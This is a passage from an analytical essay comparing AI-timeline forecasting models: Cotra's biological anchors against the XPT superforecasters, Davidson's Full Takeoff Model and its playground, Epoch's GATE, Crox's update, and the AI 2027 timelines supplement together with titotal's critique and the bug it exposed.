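With the superforecasters' inputs, Cotra's model gives a probability of about 35% for transformative AI by 2070. After the tournament, the Institute asked the participants directly, and the median superforecaster's answer was 3.75%. This gap of about 31 percentage points is disagreement that remains even when the model uses the superforecasters' own inputs.

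The comparison is starker for 2100. Cotra's inputs give 78% and the superforecasters' inputs give 60%, but the superforecasters' survey answer was 3%. The change of inputs accounts for only 18 of the 75 points between Cotra's result and their stated view. Most of the disagreement would therefore remain even if Cotra accepted their view on every input the tournament covered, although someone who looked only at the spreadsheet would conclude that they differ from her mainly over how quickly companies will increase their budgets.

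The definition of transformative AI might explain some of the difference. For the survey, the Institute defined it as a year in which world GDP is more than 15% above its previous peak. That is a lower bar than Cotra's, but her spreadsheet only estimates when a training run becomes affordable, and the user has to assume that the growth will follow. A forecaster could accept the 35% as an estimate about computation and still doubt that any AI would make the world economy grow that fast.

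The superforecasters' other answers suggest that many did doubt it. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) compares the tournament and survey results.

| | By 2050 | By 2070 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's model with superforecasters' inputs | 20% | 35% | 60% |
| The philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists (tournament) | 20.5% | | 75% |
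| AGI exists (survey) | | 13% | |
| Transformative AI exists (survey) | | 3.75% | |
| World GDP grows by over 15% in a year (survey) | | | 3% |

If the milestone is Bostrom's verdict, the superforecasters' own forecast nearly matches the model's for 2050 and is higher for 2100, so the residual seen above disappears. If it is AGI as the survey defined it, meaning cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour or an equally profound transformation, the 2070 residual is 22 points instead of 31. The size of the residual therefore depends heavily on which answer counts as the forecasters' view of transformative AI.

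The superforecasters may not have had one settled view. They gave a higher probability to 15% growth by 2070 than by 2100, which is inconsistent because anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. About 26% of them put AGI by 2070 at even odds or better, but 38% agreed that it would arrive within 50 years. The Institute ran the survey between November 2022 and February 2023, while ChatGPT was becoming famous, with no reward for accuracy and no discussion. In all, 78 superforecasters responded, more than twice as many as had answered the questions behind the inputs. The low figure for growth isn't an accident of the survey, since the median for 15% growth by 2100 was also low, at 2.75%, in the tournament itself, where the Institute did reward forecasters.

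The other obvious possible explanation is the training requirement. The tournament had no question about it, so the Institute kept Cotra's distribution. With the superforecasters' inputs, the largest training run in 2070 would cost about $1.6 billion and use about 3 × 10^30 FLOP. That is far more compute than the lifetime anchor requires, and Cotra gave that anchor alone a weight of 5%. To get 3.75% from the spreadsheet with these inputs, a user would have to put almost all the weight on requirements that would still be too expensive to meet in 2070.

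The superforecasters may have believed that the training requirement was extreme. But based on their comments, the Institute thought they were unlikely to accept the model's assumptions at all, in which case no training requirement can be inferred from their answers. The 35% and 3.75% figures are compatible with an extreme training requirement, doubt about economic growth, or rejection of compute-based models, and the exercise can't distinguish among these explanations.

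### The same forecasts with another training requirement

In May 2023 Epoch released an interactive model called the Direct Approach. It works much like Cotra's, but it estimates the training requirement from scaling laws instead of from the brain. Scaling laws describe the measured relationship between a model's performance and the computation and data used to train it. Hadshar and the Institute also ran the tournament forecasts through this model, averaging five runs because its results vary slightly each time.

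Spending growth was again the biggest cause of the gap between the medians, which were 2036 with Epoch's default settings and 2065 with the superforecasters' inputs. Epoch's range was 34% to 91% a year, and the superforecasters' was 6% to 11%. Algorithmic progress was a close second, but this time the superforecasters' forecasts were slower than the default. They expected gains of 0.09 to 0.2 OOM a year, while Epoch's range started at 0.21 in one version of the comparison and 0.35 in another. The same forecasts, which were about image classifiers, had looked optimistic next to Cotra's default.

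The mismatch also appears in the Direct Approach, which derives the training requirement from a different source. With the superforecasters' inputs, it gives a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070, which is even further from their survey answer of 3.75% than the biological anchors result. With the experts' inputs, it gives 65%, compared with their survey answer of 16%. However, both models share the assumption that a sufficiently large training run is what is needed to reach transformative AI.

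### Whose other inputs stay fixed

Hadshar also chose her own inputs after reviewing both sides' arguments. She assumed that spending would start at $650 million in 2025 and double every three years, and that the training requirement would halve every 1.3 to 2.3 years. The spreadsheet returned 53% by 2050, slightly more than with Cotra's inputs. Hadshar would not call this her own timeline, because she had not formed a view on the training requirement.

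Kokotajlo told her that the requirement was by far the most important crux. If he kept all of Cotra's other inputs and replaced only the distribution for the requirement with one he found reasonable, the median was around 2030. A more extreme distribution than Cotra's could push the date arbitrarily far into the future. He regarded the tournament comparison as practice for the real task of thinking about the requirement.

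Hadshar agreed that the requirement was more subjective than the other inputs and mattered more. But she pointed out that the other inputs were negligible only for someone with Kokotajlo's view of the requirement. For anyone who shares Cotra's view, the superforecasters' inputs move the median by 40 years.

The table shows why both can be right. Three of the medians are spreadsheet results reported by Kokotajlo and the Institute. The fourth is a rough calculation with the simple formula. It assumes a 2020 requirement of 10^29 FLOP, which is about how much compute would be affordable in 2030 under Cotra's other inputs.

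| | Cotra's other inputs | Superforecasters' other inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's training requirement | 2050 | about 2090 |
| Kokotajlo's training requirement | about 2030 | about 2034 to 2039 |

The later date in the last cell applies if algorithmic progress stops at two OOMs, as Cotra assumed for the short-horizon anchor. Switching to the superforecasters' inputs delays the date by 40 years under Cotra's requirement but by only 4 to 9 years under Kokotajlo's. Switching from Cotra's requirement to Kokotajlo's brings the date forward by 20 years with Cotra's other inputs and by more than 50 with the superforecasters'. This is because the computation for a low requirement becomes affordable while algorithms are still improving quickly, whereas the wait for a high one extends into the decades when growth depends on the slow-moving budgets and chip prices.

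Another participant in the exchange argued that the requirement is the crux between Kokotajlo and Cotra because they roughly agree on everything else, whereas Kokotajlo would also have to argue with the superforecasters about spending. The commenter added that forecasters who came to share Kokotajlo's requirement would probably also expect more spending. This is plausible, since Cotra's high budgets assume that companies have an incentive to spend more when a transformative model is nearly within reach. If so, hardly anyone would hold the position in the bottom right cell, and changing one input at a time is a misleading way to estimate how persuading the forecasters would change their predictions.

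### How the near-term inputs turned out

The spending forecasts baffled Kokotajlo, and the evidence soon supported him. The superforecasters' median for the end of 2024 was $35 million, but Epoch estimated that GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022, cost about $50 million. OpenAI had therefore passed the forecast two years early, at about the time the superforecasters were making it. Their median for 2030 was only about $100 million. Kokotajlo noted that Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, roughly half of it as computation. Another commenter defended the forecasts as low but not ridiculous, because the superforecasters wrote before ChatGPT and before outsiders had serious information about GPT-4.

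Cotra had doubts about her spending figure in 2022, when falling technology shares made a billion-dollar training run by 2025 seem a little less likely to her. But Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective found that her figure was close, and the superforecasters' figure is too far from hers to be close as well.

Epoch's 2023 estimate for the best chips was 4.2 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar. The superforecasters' forecast of 7 × 10^17 for 2024 was too low by a factor of six, and the true value was outside their range. Cotra's 2020 figure, which she used to reach her 2050 median, was even further off. In 2022 she raised it almost tenfold to account for a better chip, bulk discounts and more efficient use of the hardware, and the new figure was nearly right.

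One team of superforecasters reported that five of its eight members had used faulty data, and that many had relied on an outdated Wikipedia article. As a result, they predicted future computing prices that were worse than those already available. Part of the apparent disagreement in the spreadsheet about the future of computing therefore came from a mistake about current prices, which someone could have corrected in 2022 by looking one up.

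The superforecasters predicted algorithmic progress more accurately than Cotra did. They expected the compute requirement to halve every 1.6 years, while she expected 2 to 3.5 years. Both forecasts were too slow by the retrospective's measure, which put the halving time at about 0.6 years. However, the superforecasters were forecasting progress in image classifiers, not language models.

The tournament's experts started with much higher spending forecasts than the superforecasters but lowered them after discussion with that group, which made their forecasts less accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reviews 38 questions that have since resolved and finds a similar pattern in four about AI benchmarks, where superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the progress that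 occurred, and domain experts 24.6%. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both did worse than an algorithm that simply extended the existing trend.

These errors discredit the date of 2090, because slow growth in spending was the main reason for it. They are weaker evidence against the 3.75%, which did not follow from those inputs. The Forecasting Research Institute also found no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their views on long-term risks, so a bad forecast of training costs is a poor guide to who is right about 2070. If the superforecasters adopted Hadshar's inputs but kept their survey answer, they would have to explain why their probability for 2070 is below 4% when the model gives 53% by 2050.

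## The Full Takeoff Model, GATE and their public playgrounds

In Cotra's spreadsheet, AI contributes nothing until a project can afford to train a transformative model. Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy built the Full Takeoff Model to cover the years just before that, when AI might already do a substantial share of the world's work, including designing better chips and algorithms. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) uses the model to estimate how long it will take to get from AI that can automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can automate all of them. The model also gives a date for full automation, so forecasters use it for timelines too.

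### From a fifth of the work to all of it

Davidson weights tasks by their economic value in 2020. He counts a task as automatable if organisations would profit from reorganising their work around the AI, could do so within a year, and would have enough computing power to run all the copies they need.

His best guess is that training AI capable of full automation would take 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. The other main input, the effective-compute gap, is the number of orders of magnitude between that requirement and the requirement for automating 20% of tasks. His best guess for the gap is four, which puts the 20% requirement at 10^32 FLOP, but he considers anything from one to eight plausible.

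Davidson acknowledges that the evidence for the size of the gap is thin, and his estimate of four OOMs is a compromise between arguments that give different numbers. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much computation to train as GPT-2, and he guesses that two more jumps of that size might cross the gap, which would make it about five OOMs. An argument from brain size gives a smaller number. If a brain 10% larger adds about 5 IQ points, one ten times larger would add about 120, and a network ten times larger needs perhaps 100 times as much computation to train, or two OOMs.

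The time needed to cross the gap is again a distance divided by a speed. The speed is the growth of effective compute in the largest training run:

> effective compute = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Because the three factors multiply, their growth rates add. Davidson calculates that if only human investment drove them, their product would grow by about 0.5 OOM a year, so crossing four OOMs would take eight years.

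### How automation feeds back

Suppose AI takes over half of all tasks. People can then put twice as much effort into the other half, which doubles total output as long as the AI keeps up. Companies can also run many more AI copies than there were workers, but the gain from this is limited because the human half becomes the bottleneck. In a simplified version of the model, if AI performs a share *x* of the tasks, it multiplies output by something between

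> 1/(1 − *x*) and 1/(1 − *x*)^(1 + 1/|ρ|)

The parameter ρ is negative and measures how well extra work on one task can make up for a shortage on another. The further below zero it is, the tighter the bottleneck. Davidson uses −0.5, which makes the exponent 3. Automating half the tasks then multiplies output by 2 to 8, and automating three quarters multiplies it by 4 to 64.

The full model applies this logic separately to goods and services, hardware research and software research. Epoch's *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out a production function for each, which combines labour, capital and effective compute. More research improves chips and algorithms. This increases effective compute, which automates more tasks. In Davidson's fit to past data, each doubling of cumulative research spending brings about 5 doublings of FLOP per dollar but only 1.25 doublings of software efficiency.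 Some tasks need machines or, in software research, computation for experiments, so even an unlimited supply of AI workers could not speed up production or research indefinitely.

Investment responds to progress mostly through a single event, which Davidson calls "wake-up", when AI can automate 6% of tasks. From then on, the share of the world's computation that goes into the largest training run triples each year until it reaches a cap, and worldwide spending on AI computation doubles about every three years. Research budgets also grow faster. Economic growth adds to spending because the model sets spending as a share of world output. Davidson describes these rules as hacky because they don't model why anyone would invest.

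With additional bottlenecks included and no automation, crossing the gap takes about 12 years. Automation cuts this to 5.

### One model, several default dates

With Davidson's best guesses as inputs, the model has full automation arriving in 2044. The date moves about five years earlier if developers can make up for a smaller training run by letting the AI think for longer, which probably explains why the AI Futures Project gives the model's original forecast as 2040. Davidson also ran the model 10,000 times with randomly drawn inputs, a Monte Carlo analysis, and got a median of 2043. The *Description* reports 2045 for the same kind of analysis. Two people citing this model can therefore give dates five years apart without disagreeing about anything.

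The feedback also changes how much a disagreement about the training requirement matters. Davidson compares his dates with those from Cotra's model:

| Training requirement (FLOP) | Effective-compute gap | Cotra's model | Full Takeoff Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^33 | 3 OOMs | 2043 | 2038 |
| 10^36 | 4 OOMs | 2050 | 2044 |
| 10^39 | 6 OOMs | 2062 | 2050 |

People who disagree by six OOMs about the compute requirement are 19 years apart in Cotra's model but only 12 in Davidson's, partly because Davidson widened the gap along with the requirement. For a given requirement, a wider gap makes full automation arrive sooner, because partial automation starts at a lower level of compute and has longer to speed up research. It also makes the transition from partial to full automation slower. A setting that is "aggressive" for takeoff speed can therefore be conservative for timelines, which is easy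 to get wrong when moving a slider.

### The playground at takeoffspeeds.com

Epoch coded the model and put it on a public website, takeoffspeeds.com. According to Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, visitors can enter their own parameters and see graphs of the main variables and tables summarising the results. The parameters include the training requirement, the gap, the returns to research and the growth of investment before and after wake-up. The site also includes Davidson's reasons for his own values, a mathematical description of the model, and reports on two Monte Carlo analyses, a comparison of scenarios and a ranking of parameters by importance.

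A visitor cannot change the model's basic assumptions. In the model, every improvement in algorithms multiplies effective compute, and capability rises smoothly as effective compute grows. Data is not an input, and companies put each new AI to work without delay. Someone who thinks that progress will stall for lack of training data, or that businesses will take a decade to adopt AI, can only approximate that view by distorting some other parameter.

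### Crox's update

In early 2025 John Crox used the playground to update Davidson's forecast. He made two changes and reported their effects separately and together.

The first change used Epoch's newer measurements of growth, including a roughly threefold yearly gain from better algorithms. Crox put the combined growth in effective compute at about 12-fold a year, compared with 2.5-fold in the original model. (Alexander's retrospective, which draws on Crox's work, gives 10.7 and 3.6.)

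Crox couldn't enter these numbers directly, because the model calculates software progress from research effort. He left the returns at 1.25 doublings of efficiency per doubling of effort and raised the growth of effort until the output matched Epoch's figure. This required effort to grow 2.4-fold a year, since 2.4^1.25 is about 3. This is a sensible way to calibrate a model, but the 2.4 isn't a finding about how quickly AI companies hire researchers or buy chips. Comparing it with Davidson's value for the same parameter would suggest a disagreement about research budgets, when Crox had only changed the estimate of software progress.

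For the second change, Crox estimated that AI systems in late 2024 could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks and had an effective compute of about 10^27 FLOP. In Davidson's model, going from 1% to 100% of tasks takes six orders of magnitude more effective compute. Working up from 2.5%, Crox estimated that full automation would require 2 × 10^32 FLOP, almost four orders of magnitude below Davidson's 10^36.

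| | Davidson's training requirement | Crox's training requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson's growth rates | 2040 | 2032 |
| Epoch's measured growth | late 2034 | late 2028 |

Crox attributes about half of the total change to the growth data. That is right if the growth data goes in first, since it then accounts for more than 5 of the roughly 11 years. If the new requirement goes in first, the growth data accounts for only about 3. Averaged over both orders, the requirement accounts for about 7 years.

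So the larger share of the update depends on the weaker evidence. Crox calls the growth figures uncontroversial but admits that the 2.5% is hard to support with data. He based it on tests in which AI matched skilled researchers on tasks of half an hour to a few hours, and on interviews with researchers about what they expected AI to automate. He also used a share of research tasks to estimate the requirement for the whole economy. If AI research is easier to automate than other work, as Davidson assumes, AI could automate less than 2.5% of the economy in 2024, and the requirement should be higher.

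The updated run's estimate that 2025 systems automate about 20% of research tasks also looks wrong, since it is roughly twice what Crox expected. He attributes this to the shape of Davidson's curve relating effective compute to tasks automated, which rises quickly at first, and says it has little effect on the final date.

Crox's overall estimate of about 2030 is the mean of three scenarios he built in spreadsheets. He wanted growth to slow in particular years as training runs became too expensive, and the playground's sliders couldn't do this precisely enough. Full automation arrives in 2027 or 2028 in the central scenario, at the end of 2026 in the aggressive one and around 2035 in the conservative one.

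When he moved to spreadsheets, he lost the feedback loops. Growth follows rates that he set by hand, and AI speeds up research only in a final year of rapid progress that he added separately. He defends this by arguing that AI contributes little in the model until about a year before full automation. But the feedback loops were Davidson's main addition to Cotra's method, and the 2030 estimate mostly omits them.

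Narrowing the gap also has opposite effects in the spreadsheets and the playground. For his aggressive scenario, Crox narrowed it from 6 OOMs to 4.5, which brings full automation sooner in his spreadsheet but would delay it in the playground. The playground holds the requirement for full automation fixed, so a narrower gap means partial automation starts later. Crox held the present level of automation fixed, so a narrower gap means the requirement is closer. Two people who agree that the gap is 4.5 OOMs could therefore move their forecasts in opposite directions.

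### GATE turns investment into an output

In March 2025 Epoch released a more ambitious model, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model (GATE), with its own playground. The accompanying paper, *GATE* (2025), describes it as an integrated assessment model. Models of this type are best known from climate economics, where they cover both a physical process and the economy that drives it.

GATE takes the idea of a gap from Davidson but starts it at a different point. If *f*₀ is the share of tasks that AI has automated at the start of the simulation, Δ is the gap and *d* is the number of OOMs still to go before full automation, then

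> share of tasks automated = 1 − (1 − *f*₀) × *d*/Δ

once *d* is smaller than Δ. Before that, the share stays at *f*₀. With *f*₀ at 10% and a gap of four OOMs, AI that is two OOMs short of the requirement can do 55% of tasks. Davidson measures the gap from 20% of tasks, GATE measures it from wherever automation stands at the start, and Crox's 6 OOMs run from 1%, so nobody can carry a value from one of these models to another without converting it.

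AI workers and people then combine into a single quantity of effective labour, *L*, with the same kind of bottleneck as in Davidson's model. GATE's default for ρ is −0.65, at which automating half of all tasks can raise effective labour at most about sixfold. World output is

> *Y* = *L*^(1−α−μ) × *K*^α × *F*^μ

where *K* is ordinary capital, *F* is anything that people cannot produce more of, such as land, and the exponents α and μ say how much each contributes.

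GATE's biggest change is in how it determines investment. It assumes an all-knowing planner who divides world output each year between consumption, ordinary capital, chips and research to give a typical household the most valuable consumption over time. This planner replaces the wake-up rule and the growth rate for spending. Buying chips quickly costs disproportionately more, and about 30% of the chip stock wears out or becomes obsolete each year, but the planner foresees the benefits of full automation and invests long before they arrive.

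This makes it hard to enter a common disagreement about how fast spending will grow. The Forecasting Research Institute could enter the superforecasters' slow spending growth directly into Cotra's spreadsheet. A GATE user with that view has to look for a discount rate, a cost of expansion or a degree of investor uncertainty that makes the planner spend as little as the user expects. Several combinations might work, and the user may not believe any of them.

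### Defaults that the modellers don't believe

The AI Futures Project reports that GATE reaches full automation in 2034 with its median parameters. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that the default run has the world economy growing by 23% in 2027, which they consider extremely unlikely. The planner's best investment in AI for 2025 is $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output. According to Epoch AI's launch post, *GATE* (2025), even 10% of world output would be about 50 times what the world was spending on computation for AI.

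Potlogea and Ho tried to make the model's predictions less extreme with three optional settings. The first makes research less productive, to represent companies that capture only part of the benefit of their discoveries. The second makes the planner unsure whether AI will ever automate more than 30% of tasks, and the third prevents workers from moving out of automated jobs. With all three switched on, the economy still grows by 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, and by more than 30% a year around full automation. Initial investment is also far too high, and the first two settings together reduce it only from 24% of world output to about 15%.

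They take this as some evidence that the world is investing too little in AI, although they admit they can't identify the main reason for the discrepancy. A simpler explanation is that the model is wrong about investors. If so, the 2034 date applies to a world that invests a quarter of its income in AI, and the real world should reach the same point later unless another error offsets this one.

The defaults also fail one of the tests for a shared model, because the modellers' inputs don't reproduce their own view. Epoch AI tells users that the outputs are conditional forecasts, not its predictions. Potlogea and Ho chose the defaults from published evidence and expert opinion, and they worry that adding ever more bottlenecks would amount to forcing the model to give the answer they wanted. That is a good reason to leave the inputs alone, and it protects GATE from the complaint people made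 about Kokotajlo's use of Cotra's spreadsheet. But users still see the default result first and may take it for a forecast. The economics podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* introduces GATE with the 23% figure and the hosts' astonishment at it, so the hosts and the modellers largely agreed about that number.

Most of the criticism of GATE that Potlogea and Ho describe concerns the model's structure rather than its parameter values. Sceptics object that it leaves out the slow spread of new technology, the robots that manual work would require, and companies' market power. Some AI researchers think its predictions are much too conservative, because it leaves out growth in general productivity and because AI might improve its own software very quickly without much more hardware. In GATE, software can improve that fast only if the whole economy grows by something like 1,000%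 a year, so no setting represents these researchers' view.

The strength of bottlenecks is an exception, since anyone who thinks they are tighter can lower ρ. Potlogea and Ho report that even much tighter bottlenecks usually don't prevent very fast growth. They contrast their results with the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add less than 2% to US output over ten years, but they don't work out which settings would reproduce it. Doing so would show whether his estimate differs from GATE's results because of ρ, the number of tasks AI will be able to do, or something the model doesn't contain.

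### What a playground does for a dispute

The main benefit is that other people can check a claim, which they couldn't do with Kokotajlo's 2030. Crox listed his changes and shared his scenario files, so a critic who rejects the 2.5% but accepts the growth data can read off late 2034, or enter another requirement and see the result. GATE's playground lets users save several runs and compare them.

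It is also a quick way to find out which inputs are worth arguing about. Davidson and Epoch systematically moved each parameter from its conservative to its aggressive value while holding the others fixed. They found that the training requirement mattered most for takeoff speed, followed by the gap. Most visitors do something similar by hand, one slider at a time. Epoch calls its own analysis superficial, and varying one input at a time can't show how the inputs interact, as they did in Crox's update.

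Sliders also let people choose implausible combinations of values. Davidson thinks a low training requirement makes fast growth in investment more likely, since spending would start from a lower base, and that a high requirement probably comes with a wide gap. His Monte Carlo analysis includes these correlations. It also redraws combinations that imply AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research, which lowers the median gap from 4 OOMs to 3.3. The playground makes neither adjustment when a visitor changes only the training requirement.

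GATE offers ready-made bundles that set parameters to their median, 5th or 95th percentile values. The 5th and 95th percentile bundles produce results much more extreme than their labels suggest, unless the parameters are strongly correlated. If two parameters are independent, the chance that both are at or below their 5th percentile is 1 in 400, and with more parameters it soon becomes negligible.

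People can use a playground for a long time without knowing what it calculates, and this is the least visible problem. Crox studied Davidson's model more closely than most visitors would, yet he wrote that he didn't fully understand how it handles the cost of training while algorithms are improving. It looked to him as if the largest training run might be recalculated continuously and finish instantly, which would speed up the feedback loop when it matters most. GATE's software may also fail to find the planner's best plan. Epoch warns that results become unreliable for some parameter ranges and advises users to change the settings slightly when an answer looks strange. A user who doesn't do this could mistake a numerical error for a crux.

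Even users who understand the equations may leave them unchanged to keep results comparable. Crox was mostly unconvinced by Davidson's curve from effective compute to tasks and would have preferred a smoother one, but he kept the original so that readers could compare his results with Davidson's. He had tested the alternative and found it made little difference. Someone comparing only the inputs of the two forecasts would wrongly conclude that he and Davidson agree about the curve.

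## The AI 2027 timelines supplement and the criticism of its code

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which a leading AI company automates its own research during 2027 and soon builds superintelligence. Almost a million people visited the website within weeks. The story came with several research supplements, and the one on timelines explains why 2027 seemed plausible. It has no interactive sliders, but the forecasters published the code for their simulation, which is about 300 lines long.

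*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when a leading company will have a superhuman coder. Each copy of this AI must finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer, and the company must be able to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many copies as it has research engineers. The AI doesn't have to be good at deciding which experiments to run.

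Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, Nikola Jurkovic of Harvard University and the forecasting company FutureSearch each supplied their own inputs. The supplement contains two models, and these are the median dates:

| | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon-extension model | 2027 | 2027 | not run |
| Benchmarks-and-gaps model | 2028 | 2027 | 2032 |
| All-things-considered view | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |

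Lifland's own forecast was two or three years later than his models' dates because he thought the factors they left out were more likely to cause delays than to speed things up. FutureSearch added about a year. *Superhuman coding in AI 2027* gives FutureSearch's reasons, including government intervention, trouble at the leading companies, and the chance that those companies don't fully prioritise building a superhuman coder.

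### Extending the time-horizon trend

The first model extrapolates METR's time-horizon measurements. It starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025, which could complete, with 80% reliability, tasks that took a skilled human up to 15 minutes. The forecasters then estimate the time horizon a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic's median was 1.5 months of human work. Lifland's was 10 years, partly because METR's tasks are tidier than real ones and its human testers weren't the best in their field.

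Both forecasters thought the horizon was doubling about every 4.5 months. They were unsure whether this would continue, and split their probability among three curves. Lifland gave 45% to exponential growth, in which the doubling time stays constant, and 45% to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. He gave 10% to a curve that slows down. Jurkovic gave the three curves 50%, 40% and 10%, respectively.

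The simulation adds about four months for making the AI cheap and fast enough, and subtracts about one because companies have better models internally than they have released. It then shortens the projected time on every curve to account for AI speeding up AI research.

### Why the superexponential curve reaches infinity

Suppose the first doubling takes *T* months and each later one takes a fixed fraction *d* of the time of the one before. Then *n* doublings take

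> *T* + *Td* + *Td*² + … + *Td*ⁿ⁻¹ = *T* × (1 − *d*ⁿ) / (1 − *d*)

If *d* is less than 1, the doubling times shrink towards zero, and infinitely many doublings take only *T*/(1 − *d*) months in total. With *d* = 0.9 and the supplement's first doubling time of 4.5 months, the total is 45 months. A curve that starts in March 2025 therefore reaches an infinite time horizon around the end of 2028, even without AI speeding up research. The equation has no meaningful answer for later dates.

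The starting horizon doesn't appear in *T*/(1 − *d*). It determines how many doublings are needed, but the later ones take almost no time. The table shows how long each curve takes to reach Lifland's 10 work-years (20,000 hours) with a first doubling of 4.5 months, without the other adjustments.

| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |
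| 15 seconds | 22 | 100 months | 41 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 52 | 234 months | 45 months |

Assuming that AI in 2025 was sixty billion times worse delays the exponential forecast by more than 13 years and the superexponential forecast by 8 months.

The superexponential curve also reduces the effect of disagreements about the required horizon. Lifland's required horizon is about 80 times Jurkovic's, which is the most noticeable difference between their inputs. This puts their dates 29 months apart on the exponential curve, but only 8 months apart on the superexponential one.

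The result is much more sensitive to *d*. Starting from 15 minutes, the superexponential curve takes 28 months if *d* is 0.85 and 51 months if it is 0.95. Yet the original code fixed *d* at 0.9 in every superexponential run, which hid an important uncertainty, as the fixed halving times did in Cotra's spreadsheet.

### Benchmarks and gaps

Lifland preferred the second model, which lists the remaining obstacles separately. It begins when AI saturates RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks, by matching roughly what the best human could do in eight hours. The forecasters then estimate how many months of progress, at the speed of 2024, each further step would take. These are their medians:

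| Step after RE-Bench | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without ready-made feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several interacting projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Lower cost and higher speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

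Here the shared model helps locate the disagreement. Lifland's medians add up to about 43 months and FutureSearch's to about 75. Because the steps are added together at this stage, each step's share of the gap is the same whatever order one swaps the estimates in. The largest share, 12 months, comes from the step where AI must work from a vague description without tests to check its results. FutureSearch was more optimistic than Lifland about longer tasks, the only step that depends on the time-horizon curve.

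*Comments on AI 2027* objects that this way of forecasting has a poor record, because people discover new gaps once AI has crossed the old ones. The forecasters allow for this in the table's last row, which has less evidence behind it than any other row.

### What titotal found

*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, published in June by a computational physicist who blogs under the pseudonym titotal (2025), was the most detailed criticism. He read the code, turned its steps into equations and plotted the results against METR's data. He objected mostly to the structure of the models, but he also found places where the code didn't match the write-up.

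He began with the reasons for the superexponential curve. The first was that companies had been releasing new models sooner after training them. He pointed out that this makes recent progress look faster than it was, so it counts against the curve. The second was that METR's doubling time had fallen from 7 months to 3.5 in the most recent data, which could equally be a one-time gain or a switch to a faster exponential. The third was that going from one-week to one-year tasks might be about twice as easy as going from one-hour to one-week tasks. This matches the formula, since each jump is roughly six doublings and 0.9⁶ is about one half, but titotal doubted that it was true of AI, which has far fewer examples of long projects to learn from. The fourth was that superhuman AI should have an infinite time horizon, but the supplement itself said it was unclear whether this followed.

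A Reddit user had already rerun the simulation with the starting horizon cut from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely arrival date stayed in mid-2026, but the median moved to 2035 because only some of the runs use the superexponential curve.

To test the model against past data, titotal ran the simulation backwards. A model of steady trends should roughly reproduce the years before its starting date, and this one didn't. Once he included the effect of AI on research, the superexponential curve fitted METR's past measurements badly. The backward run also implied that AI research was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, but Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools made algorithmic progress only 3% to 30% faster.

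He found that he couldn't choose a curve from the past data either. He fitted two faster-than-exponential curves, each with three adjustable parameters, to METR's 11 data points, and both fitted almost equally well. By 2030, one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. With looser assumptions about which points to trust, he drew six curves whose dates for a superhuman coder ranged from less than a year away to never.

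The mismatches between the code and the write-up were easier to establish. The supplement describes a curve, fitted to past RE-Bench scores, that predicts saturation in 2026. The code doesn't use that curve, and instead draws the saturation date from a range each forecaster entered. Lifland's range ran from September 2025 to January 2031. At first titotal called this a falsehood, but he apologised after learning that the write-up listed the ranges in a table. He still thought most readers would assume the fitted curve affected the result.

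The website also had a graph of time horizons rising towards March 2027, when the superhuman coder arrives in the story. Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander, who both worked on *AI 2027*, had shared versions of it as new AI models came out and noted that the new results fitted the prediction. But the graph's caption said that each doubling got 15% easier, while the simulation used 10%, and none of the code that titotal examined could have drawn the graph. Lifland confirmed that the graph was only meant to give a rough idea of the forecast.

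### What the forecasters conceded

Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before it appeared, answered it in the comments on behalf of himself and Kokotajlo, and paid titotal a $500 bounty. Later in the year, AI Futures Project published a much longer answer, *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*.

The most consequential concession concerned the backward run. The model multiplies the speed of algorithmic progress by a factor that rises from about 1.1 in 2025 to Lifland's estimate of 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrives. If *p* is the share of the distance covered, the code calculated

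> multiplier = 1.1 × (8.5 / 1.1)ᵖ

Lifland had meant to apply this kind of growth only to the part of the multiplier above 1:

> multiplier = 1 + 0.1 × (7.5 / 0.1)ᵖ

Halfway to the milestone, the formula in the code gives a speedup of 3.06, while the intended formula gives 1.87. Extrapolated backwards to *p* = −0.5, the intended formula gives 1.01, meaning that AI made almost no difference to research. The formula in the code gives 0.4, as if AI had once made algorithmic progress less than half as fast as it would have been without AI. Fixing the bug made the median date nine months later.

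The fix also improved the superexponential curve's match with past time horizons, though it made the exponential curve's match worse. The AI Futures Project admits that the improvement was largely luck, since nobody had run the model backwards before publishing it. Doing so would have exposed the bug, because it produced absurd results for the past. In the forecast, the bug brought the date somewhat closer, which nobody could recognise as an error.

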